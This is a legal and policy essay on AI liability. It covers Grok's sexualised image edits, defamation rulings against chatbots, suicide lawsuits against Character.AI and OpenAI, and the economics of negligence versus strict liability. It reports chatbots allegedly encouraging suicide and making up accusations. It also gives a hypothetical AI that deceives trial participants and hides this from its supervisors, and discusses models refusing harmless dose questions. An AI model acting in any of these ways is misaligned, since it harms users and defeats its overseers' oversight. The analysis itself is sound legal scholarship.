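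The defence is partly right. A man who asks for a picture of his colleague undressed has chosen the victim and knows that she hasn't agreed, so he deserves more blame than an engineer who never heard of her. But that doesn't mean that only he is to blame. Tauchnitz argues in *The Grok Scandal Forces Reckoning on AI, Consent and Gendered Harms* that when harm is foreseeable, responsibility can't rest with individual users alone, and the earlier discussion of foreseeable misuse supports the same conclusion.

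The Harwood case is also the company's most favourable example. If he did get round serious safeguards with elaborate prompts, the company can say it tried. On 14 January Musk similarly blamed "adversarial hacking" for any illegal results. Hacking can't explain the surge in images at the start of the month, when a short request in plain English was enough.

A better version of the defence compares Grok with ordinary image editors. People have used Photoshop to make fake nudes for decades, and few think its maker should be held responsible for them. Just Security mentions a similar comparison to a hammer, which is equally good for building a house and breaking a window.

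Grok does differ from a traditional image editor, though. Someone who fakes a picture with an editor needs skill and perhaps an hour, and makes every decision about how the body will look. Grok did that work in seconds and published the result to an audience. It posted millions of images in under two weeks, while one of the largest deepfake forums, now closed, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. xAI's own computers also processed each request, so the company could have refused it, whereas the maker of an editor that runs on a customer's laptop usually doesn't know what the customer is doing.

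These are mostly differences of degree, and they would shrink if an ordinary editor added a button that undressed people. It would then be sensible to hold the editor's maker responsible too. American law may already support this view. Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content, doesn't protect a company for content it helped develop. DiResta and Szóka think that Grok's maker helps develop the content when Grok undresses someone.

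### The free-speech objection

Musk described calls to restrict Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech", and the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table" in the dispute. DiResta and Szóka reply that the word "censorship" here mixes up three claims: that a filter suppresses some images, that it is illegal, and that it violates the values behind free speech. The first is true, but the other two don't follow from it. The First Amendment restricts governments, not a company's decisions about its own product, and X's own rules already banned these images, including computer-generated ones.

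The objection has more force against a law that makes companies block such images. A model can't verify that the woman in a photograph has consented, so a cautious company would also refuse a swimwear seller who wanted to edit pictures of herself, and might refuse a cartoonist mocking a minister. State laws on intimate images typically make an exception for matters of public concern. A judge can apply that exception to a particular picture, but a filter would apply it badly. DiResta and Szóka themselves warn that strict liability for every missed image would lead companies to remove lawful material.

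Banning Grok's most notorious feature would probably restrict little political expression. Very little political argument depends on being able to undress a stranger in a photograph by typing one sentence, and cartoonists could still draw what they wanted. The restriction would grow quickly if legislators extended the ban to all sexual images, including those of invented adults, which is a reason to define the banned capability narrowly.

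### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Nearly a year later, none of the main regulators has reached a decision on Grok's images.

| Case | Began | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Still open |
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Still open, but narrower since October |
| Paris prosecutors | Earlier investigation of X, which they widened to include the images | In the hands of investigating judges since May |
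| Virginia and Oregon, against Musk's companies | 23 November 2026 | Newly filed |

Ofcom describes its job as judging whether sites and apps "have taken appropriate steps", which is a process standard. But it has also examined outputs as evidence. Digital Policy Alert lists a "behavioural audit" planned for February and March, in which Ofcom's researchers would test X and Grok from accounts they controlled. X had changed the product by then, so such an audit could show little about the safeguards in place in December.

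Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one concrete result, which is that X fixed a fault that sometimes let unverified accounts reach pornography behind its age gates, after investigators found the fault and raised it. In October Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It has issued no provisional notice against X and has promised another update this year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

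The French case is criminal and covers more than the images. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in an investigation that also concerned Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, prosecutors asked the judges to put Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

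The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X on 5 December 2025 came before the flood of images and concerned transparency. X had sold "verified" badges without verifying anyone and had blocked researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct those breaches, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports, but the plan did not settle the Grok case. Vergnolle sees the Grok case as the real test of the Act and wonders whether Europe needed its new ban on AI "nudification" tools as much as it needed to enforce existing law.

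The companies also face private lawsuits, including one by Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, over sexualised images of her. SpaceX, which now owns the AI business, told investors that legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million, according to Clubic.

Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law, which lets them challenge both the design and the company's description of it. Virginia says weak safeguards were a selling point, and that X misled the public in January when it said it had fixed them. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The company replies that it bans such images, adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and reports offenders to the police. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because the state only has to compare what X announced with what Grok still did. But a company that had promised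 nothing could have released the same feature without facing that claim.

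## How have courts judged harmful chatbot answers?

Regulators are still deciding what to do about Grok, but judges have already ruled on some chatbot answers. In two cases about false accusations, the AI company won the American case and lost the German one. In the American lawsuits over suicides and killings, judges have so far mainly decided whether the cases can go ahead.

### A false accusation in Georgia

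Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated American radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within an hour and a half that none of this was true.

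Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The ruling rested on three grounds, which *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes as independent of one another.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included warnings that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI had warned of mistakes in its terms, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers could be made up.

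Walters's lawyers had argued that disclaimers shouldn't be enough. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes their comparison of OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. The comparison would be stronger if the reader had been, for example, a bank employee who had never used a chatbot and might have refused Walters a loan because of the answer.

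The second ground was fault, where the company's process mattered. Georgia law compares a defendant with a reasonable publisher, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer replied that a prudent man wouldn't "unleash a system on the public" that invents false statements about people. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was, but he couldn't prove even negligence.

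The third ground was that he had suffered no harm, as he admitted under questioning. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before a court can award punitive damages.

AEI welcomes the second part of the ruling because it gives AI companies a reason to reduce errors. Law professor Goldman is more doubtful in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, and he points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard it has to meet. In ordinary negligence law, at least, leading the industry isn't always enough. Judge Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

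### A false accusation in Munich

In January 2026, Google suggested the German word for "scam" as a search term when someone typed in the name of a Munich publisher. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, then supported this suggestion. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with, listed its supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. One of the summary's sources was a law firm's warning about a different business, and that warning did not mention the publisher.

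The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Eight days later a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, but on 28 May Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), still ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

Under the German rule the court applied, a judge can order anyone who directly and unlawfully injures another's reputation to stop, even if they were not at fault. The parties therefore mainly disputed whose statement the overview was. For ordinary search results, German courts require Google to act only after somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't check the whole web and people couldn't find their way around the internet without search engines. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews.

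The court refused Google host privilege because the overview presented the material in its own words and order, and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google alone controlled the algorithms and could have compared the overview with its sources. People can also navigate the web without overviews. Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the invented claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists this last reason among the three main ones.

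Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. German law already treats newspapers this way, since many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. This seems right, because Google offers the overview to save the time that checking would take.

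Google also had to prove any claims that could seriously damage the publishers' business. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court didn't accept anonymous reviews as proof. The publishers lost on one milder claim, that they worked with a certain debt collector. It wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't.

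The ruling is a little narrower than some headlines suggested. The court raised the possibility that Google might have to check a particular statement only after somebody complains, but it didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained. The order is also preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), but that defence doesn't cover claims that no web page had made.

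### How much of the difference comes from the law?

| | *Walters*, Georgia | Google, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop |
| Did fault matter? | Yes, Walters had to prove it | No |
| Who had to prove what? | Walters had to prove all the elements of his claim | Google had to prove the truth of the most damaging claims |
| Who saw the statement? | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Potentially anyone who made the search |
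| Warnings | Several, which the reader knew about | None in the overview itself |
| Did the claimant ask for a correction? | No | Yes |

The first three rows mostly show differences in law, which explain why OpenAI's care helped it while Google's was irrelevant. But those differences depend on what each claimant asked for. If the German publishers had sought compensation, they too would generally have had to prove fault.

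The other three rows show differences of fact, which probably explain most of the disagreement about warnings. The Munich court might have judged a chatbot less harshly if it had just told its user that it couldn't read the document. A Georgia judge might have found that a reader would believe a summary that begins with "Yes" and cites a law firm. In Georgia, the publishers would still have had to prove negligence, but the overview that appeared eight days after their complaint would have been useful evidence.

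In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) supports the German approach. He argues that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, so it should also be liable when a machine writes them. This comparison is a good reason to treat the summary as Google's own statement. But it doesn't settle whether Google should pay when it took care, because an American newspaper often doesn't have to pay for an honest mistake.

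Schneier also calculates that if about 10 percent of overviews contain errors and people make 5 trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Few of the errors would be accusations, but some would. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

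In an earlier Canadian case, a company had to honour what its chatbot told a customer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt in 2024. Unlike Riehl, he had believed the answer and spent money because of it.

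### Why families sue over the design

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, she alleged product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and unfair trade practices.

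In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in central Florida, let most of these claims go ahead, including, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports, the claim of strict liability for a defective design. She rejected the argument that software can never be a product. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

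That limit explains why Garcia's lawyers framed the case as they did. American courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two mushroom hunters who had relied on an encyclopedia, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A suit based only on the harmful content of a chatbot's answers could fail for the same reason. Lawyers can more easily challenge a missing age check, because they can describe it without objecting to anything the chatbot wrote.

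In practice, complaints about a chatbot's design overlap with complaints about its answers. The best evidence that a companion app needs a safeguard is usually a conversation in which the chatbot gave terrible answers. If the family shows the jury that conversation, the jurors will judge the outputs as well, even if the judge tells them to consider the design.

Garcia's case never reached a jury. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the court refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and Character.AI later settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). So Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's view that the claims were strong enough to proceed.

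### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the victim to propose a reasonable alternative design, a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

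The choice of test can affect who wins. California allows either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under its version of risk-utility, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and doesn't require victims to propose an alternative design.

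Suppose a lonely man tells a companion chatbot at two in the morning that he can't see the point of going on. When he says he is going to bed, the chatbot says it will miss him and begs him to stay, and they talk until dawn. The next day he harms himself and is hospitalized.

A jury could apply the consumer-expectations test without any engineering evidence. Most people would probably expect a product that can discuss despair to offer help, and would certainly not expect it to keep the man awake. But the company could say that it gave him the affectionate companion he chose, or that it had warned him not to rely on the chatbot in a crisis. Oddly, the same chatbot may also begin to look less defective under this test if newspapers report many such conversations, because people will come to expect them.

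The risk-utility test avoids this problem but requires more evidence. Here are two possible changes to the chatbot, with invented figures that count each serious injury as a $1 million loss.

| Change | Injuries it prevents each year | Cost to the company | Cost to other users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot lets users leave, and offers those in distress a crisis line and a trained person | 5 ($5 million) | $1.5 million | $0.5 million, from false alarms | $3 million |
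| The chatbot refuses to discuss feelings | 6 ($6 million) | $0.1 million | $8 million, from lost comfort | −$2.1 million |

The first change is a reasonable alternative design, so its absence counts against the company. The second would prevent more injuries but take too much away from users who benefit from the conversations. Juries have to make the same comparison, though they rarely calculate it this explicitly.

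The five injuries prevented is the hardest number to find. Engineers can find it for cars by crashing both versions. An expert could replay the man's last messages a thousand times under each chatbot design and count the replies that urged him to stay. That would be good evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but it wouldn't show what he would have done after a better reply.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that the search for a feasible alternative design fits language models badly. This is true of the model itself, since no expert can point to the faulty numbers among billions and propose better ones. But a family can easily propose changes to the safeguards and features around the model, such as an age check, a limit on late-night sessions or a rule against begging.

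### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded in November that he had misused the product, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

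The first defence looks weak if it rests on the terms alone. OpenAI had good reason to expect that teenagers would use ChatGPT without reading the terms, and that some would be in distress. The second defence is stronger because it suggests that a safeguard was working at least part of the time. But the family can reply that a system which detected the danger a hundred times should have done more than repeat its advice.

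In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits so that one judge could handle the preliminary questions they share. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (2026)*, lists the parents' case, *Raine*, among them. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the suits concern GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The families allege that the model reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and provided information about self-harm.

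The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court, saying ChatGPT encouraged his belief in conspiracies against him. Courthouse News reports that Judge Seeborg let the suit continue in April, even though the mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law, according to the report.

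Families are still suing OpenAI, with four new suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

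On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges in an 83-page complaint that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states filed suits on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI promised safety without a good basis. The states cite its claims to parents, its age ratings and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it didn't keep. They also accuse it of making its models flattering and humanlike to make users dependent on them.

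These states, like Virginia in its suit over Grok, can compare the company's promises with what its chatbot did. They don't have to show that a better design would have saved a particular person. All nine state suits are at an early stage.

Florida's complaint overlaps with a private suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff in that suit says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. The company says it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the attack.

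### Free speech and other people's content

AI companies have two further defences in the United States, either of which could end a case before a jury considers the design. One is the First Amendment, which applies even when a court orders one private party to pay another for something it said. Futurism reports that Character Technologies argued that the amendment rules out liability for "allegedly harmful speech", including speech that allegedly led to a suicide.

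Conway declined to accept the First Amendment defence at that early stage, but she didn't reject it for good. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, interprets her ruling to mean that chatbot outputs aren't protected speech because no human intended to express them. She did draw on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the First Amendment protects everything an algorithm produces.

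The free-speech defence has some merit. People use chatbots to learn about politics, medicine and religion, and a court that made developers pay damages for every upsetting answer would restrict what users can read. Whether a machine intends anything seems irrelevant for those users. The defence is much weaker against a claim that a chatbot lacked an age check or a crisis line, because a developer can add either without suppressing an opinion. It is strongest when the jury would have to decide that a particular idea was too dangerous to express.

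The Munich court considered a similar argument, since German law also protects free expression. It gave Google's interest less weight because the overview came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's conviction, and because offering it was mainly a business activity. American courts may find that reasoning harder to adopt, since the First Amendment protects many businesses that sell speech. In the Florida State case, a victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

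The other defence is Section 230, which protects a social network from liability when a user posts a lie, because the content is someone else's. A chatbot's answer is harder to fit under this immunity, because the user supplies only the prompt. A developer could argue that the model merely recombines text written by other people. The Munich court's reasoning about European hosting rules suggests a good reply, that no one else wrote an invented accusation. The developer's argument would be stronger if the chatbot had accurately repeated a lie from a website.

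The clearest rulings on Section 230 defences so far concern social media. Stan writes that courts have already rejected these defences for chatbots, but *Garcia* dealt mainly with free speech. In the Californian cases about young people's mental health, the court held that the platforms weren't products but still allowed a negligence claim. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike (2024)* explains that some of the alleged breaches of duty didn't depend on treating the companies as publishers of users' posts. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a judge rejected the defence again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

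These rulings help the families suing OpenAI, because a chatbot company has a weaker claim to the immunity than a company that only hosts posts. But if the San Francisco court followed the holding about products, the families could lose their strict-liability claims and have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### When safety records become evidence

Neither test for a defective design depends on how hard the company tried. The company's records still matter, because each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before a trial. A test record or a memo about a danger can help victims prove what the company knew.

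VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, think AI companies are unusually exposed to liability because no other industry has warned so loudly about its own product. But some of these warnings would prove very little about whether a company foresaw a particular harm. A speech by Altman saying that superintelligent AI might escape human control doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw a chatbot encouraging a teenager's despair. A test report that recorded the model agreeing with suicidal users would be far stronger evidence.

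In the October complaints, the states cite whistleblowers who say OpenAI should have known about the dangers, and they allege that it rushed from one release to the next with too little testing. If that is true, the states could use the thin testing both as evidence of a failure of care and to explain why the company didn't find the fault. Iowa has gone further and made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim, in which part of the company's process is itself the alleged wrong.

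The most specific records concern individual users. The Raines' complaint says OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. Before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). Seven families sued in April, saying the company should have told the police. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. They allege that executives cared more about the company's image than about public safety (Bond, 2026).

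OpenAI says in the Florida State case that it couldn't have known. The flag makes that difficult to say here, though how difficult depends on what the flag meant. If an automatic filter marks 10,000 accounts a year and almost all belong to novelists, gamers and angry people who never hurt anyone, one more mark is weak evidence of a coming attack. If an employee then read the conversations and thought the threat was real, the company knew a great deal. The families will therefore want the records of what happened after the flag as much as the flag itself.

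VandeHei and Allen also say the companies would likely answer that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. This defense can succeed. In *Walters*, OpenAI's blunt warnings and its work on reducing errors both helped it win. A company that wrote down a danger and then did nothing about it could not make this argument.

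## Should a careful developer still pay for the harm its system does?

OpenAI won its case in Georgia partly because it had taken care, but Google's care was irrelevant in its Munich case. Legislators who write liability rules for AI have to choose between these approaches, because even a careful developer's system will eventually hurt somebody. Negligence leaves the injured person to bear that loss, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for it. Much of the debate over which rule is better concerns how each would change developers' decisions before anyone gets hurt.

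### How much care is enough?

Under the Hand formula from the drawbridge experiment, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Few AI safeguards remove a risk completely, so the formula has to compare a safeguard's cost with how much it reduces the expected harm.

Suppose a release has a 10 percent chance of doing $50 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $2 million would cut that chance to 2 percent.

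Without the safeguard: 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million

With the safeguard: 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million

The safeguard prevents $4 million of expected harm for $2 million, so leaving it out is negligent. If the safeguard cost $4.5 million, the developer could leave it out and still count as careful, although the release would be five times as likely to do harm as one with the safeguard.

Even when a developer pays for the safeguard, on average one release in fifty still does $50 million of damage, and under a negligence rule the victims get nothing.

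### Whether to release at all

The economist Steven Shavell has argued that negligence liability controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do. Suppose the release above would earn the developer $2.5 million before safety costs.

| The developer's choice | Expected profit under negligence | Expected profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 2.5 − 5 = −$2.5 million | 2.5 − 5 = −$2.5 million |
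| Release with the safeguard | 2.5 − 2 = $0.5 million | 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −$0.5 million |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 |

Under either rule, a developer that releases the model does better with the safeguard. But under negligence the careful developer gains $0.5 million by releasing the model, while under strict liability it would also have to pay for the remaining $1 million of expected harm, so it doesn't release it. If nobody else benefits from the release, not releasing the model is the better result, because the remaining expected harm exceeds the developer's gain.

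Ramakrishnan illustrates Shavell's point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk for a small pleasure, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it negligent. A driver who had to pay for every accident would think harder about the detour.

The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this a basic weakness of negligence for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release as careless in itself. In the example, such a court would compare $0.5 million of profit with $1 million of remaining harm and reach the same result as strict liability. A 1951 English case about a cricket ball supports this approach. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

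On this point, the two rules therefore differ only where courts won't question the activity itself. Ramakrishnan thinks society accepts the risks of ordinary driving but hasn't accepted the release of models with dangerous surprises. That view is plausible for a model that might attack a power grid. It's harder to imagine a court examining a restaurant-assistant company's accounts and deciding that its modest profits didn't justify being in business.

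### Benefits the developer can't charge for

The example leaves out everyone else who gains from the release. Suppose the release is also worth $1 million to people who pay nothing for it. It would then do $0.5 million more good than harm, but strict liability would still prevent it.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its product does when the developer collects only some of the benefits. The gap between the total benefits and the developer's share is probably large for general-purpose models because they have so many uses. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful products, such as vaccines, off the market.

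In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that governments should reward these benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Shavell takes a similar view. In the example, a $1 million subsidy would solve the problem, and the developer would still have to pay its victims.

But a general subsidy wouldn't affect the many smaller decisions a developer also makes about what its model will say. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask presumably want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay whenever one of those few uses the answer, it has a good reason to make the model refuse everybody. A grant for building useful AI doesn't change this, because the developer gets the money whether or not the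 model answers. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

This is a serious problem for any rule that makes developers pay for every misuse. It matters much less when the model itself misbehaves, because nobody benefits from a chatbot that encourages suicide.

A narrower rule might apply strict liability only to unusually dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already makes people pay for harm however careful they were. Ramakrishnan objects that dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from ordinary ones. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, does too. Finding flaws also helps defenders repair their systems.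 American courts are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and many developers may soon have models like these.

### Can courts judge a developer's care?

Weil argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field. Ramakrishnan thinks critics exaggerate this difficulty. A court can examine a developer's policies, its decision to release and its accident rate without understanding every calculation inside the model, just as it can judge whether a company trained its drivers properly without understanding how the drivers' brains work.

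A victim's lawyer may obtain all the right documents but still struggle to find an expert willing to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading organisations that test models, and that some of these founders may still own shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to their models.

Ramakrishnan's solution is a malfunction rule within negligence law. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user's suicide, the jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Firm A, the careful seller of restaurant assistants, could then produce its thousands of allergen tests and might still win. Firm B, which tested nothing, would have little evidence of care if its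 assistant made the same mistake.

Victims must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped a test, for example, they must show that the test would have found the fault and that the developer would have acted on it. Weil thinks this will be hard because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In one case, a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was gone. An appeals court awarded full damages even though it was doubtful that a search would have saved him.

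Weil's better argument is that negligence law gives a careful developer little legal incentive to invent new safety methods, because it generally requires only established precautions. Suppose $0.6 million of research could reduce the remaining risk in the example from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, lowering expected harm from $1 million to $0.25 million. A developer that had to pay for all its harm would fund the research because it would save $0.75 million in expected damages, while a developer liable only for negligence would save nothing.

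Sarel argues in *Restraining ChatGPT* that the choice of liability rule should also depend on whether victims can protect themselves and whether anyone knows about the risks. When ChatGPT invents an academic source, an experienced researcher can usually find out by looking it up. A rule that always made OpenAI pay would give the researcher less reason to check. The victims of a cyberattack by somebody else's AI agent may have no similar way to protect themselves. Strict liability therefore seems easier to justify when a system hurts bystanders than when users rely on an answer they could easily have checked.

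### When the developer can't afford the harm

A developer can't pay more than it owns, which weakens both rules. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of damage. Before any safety work, the chance of this is 2 percent. The company can choose among the three safety programmes in the table below. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

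| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to company and victims together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best overall. But the company can lose at most $5 billion, so a 1 percent chance of disaster costs it only $50 million on average. Under strict liability, it therefore does best with the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the company a better incentive, because extra care also improves its chance of escaping liability.

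The figures only partly support this. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would choose it, since paying $50 million with no liability is better than an expected cost of $60 million. But under Hand's formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts required it, the company would do best to return to the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Even with no safety work, its expected liability is only $100 million, so the threat of compensation can't make a $200 million programme worthwhile under either rule.

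The example better supports the outside checks that Ramakrishnan also wants, because liability alone can't deter disasters this large. A company that already faces ruinous lawsuits may even take greater risks, because it needs an enormous profit to survive and has little left to lose.

Weil wants courts to deal with the problem by punishing near misses. In his example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial through deception and coercion, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would let each participant collect another $20 million in punitive damages, so that the punitive damages total $2 billion.

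That sum makes the developer bear the full risk only if a lawsuit like this was certain. If there was one chance in ten that the fault would cause a smaller accident first, the award would have to be ten times as large, and the developer might again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if such smaller accidents are unlikely. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change these rules.

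The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. Weil says the jury would know more than a regulator did before the release, because it would have seen how the system failed. That's true, but it would also be prone to hindsight bias. At $1 trillion, each extra tenth of a percentage point in the jury's estimate adds $1 billion to the award.

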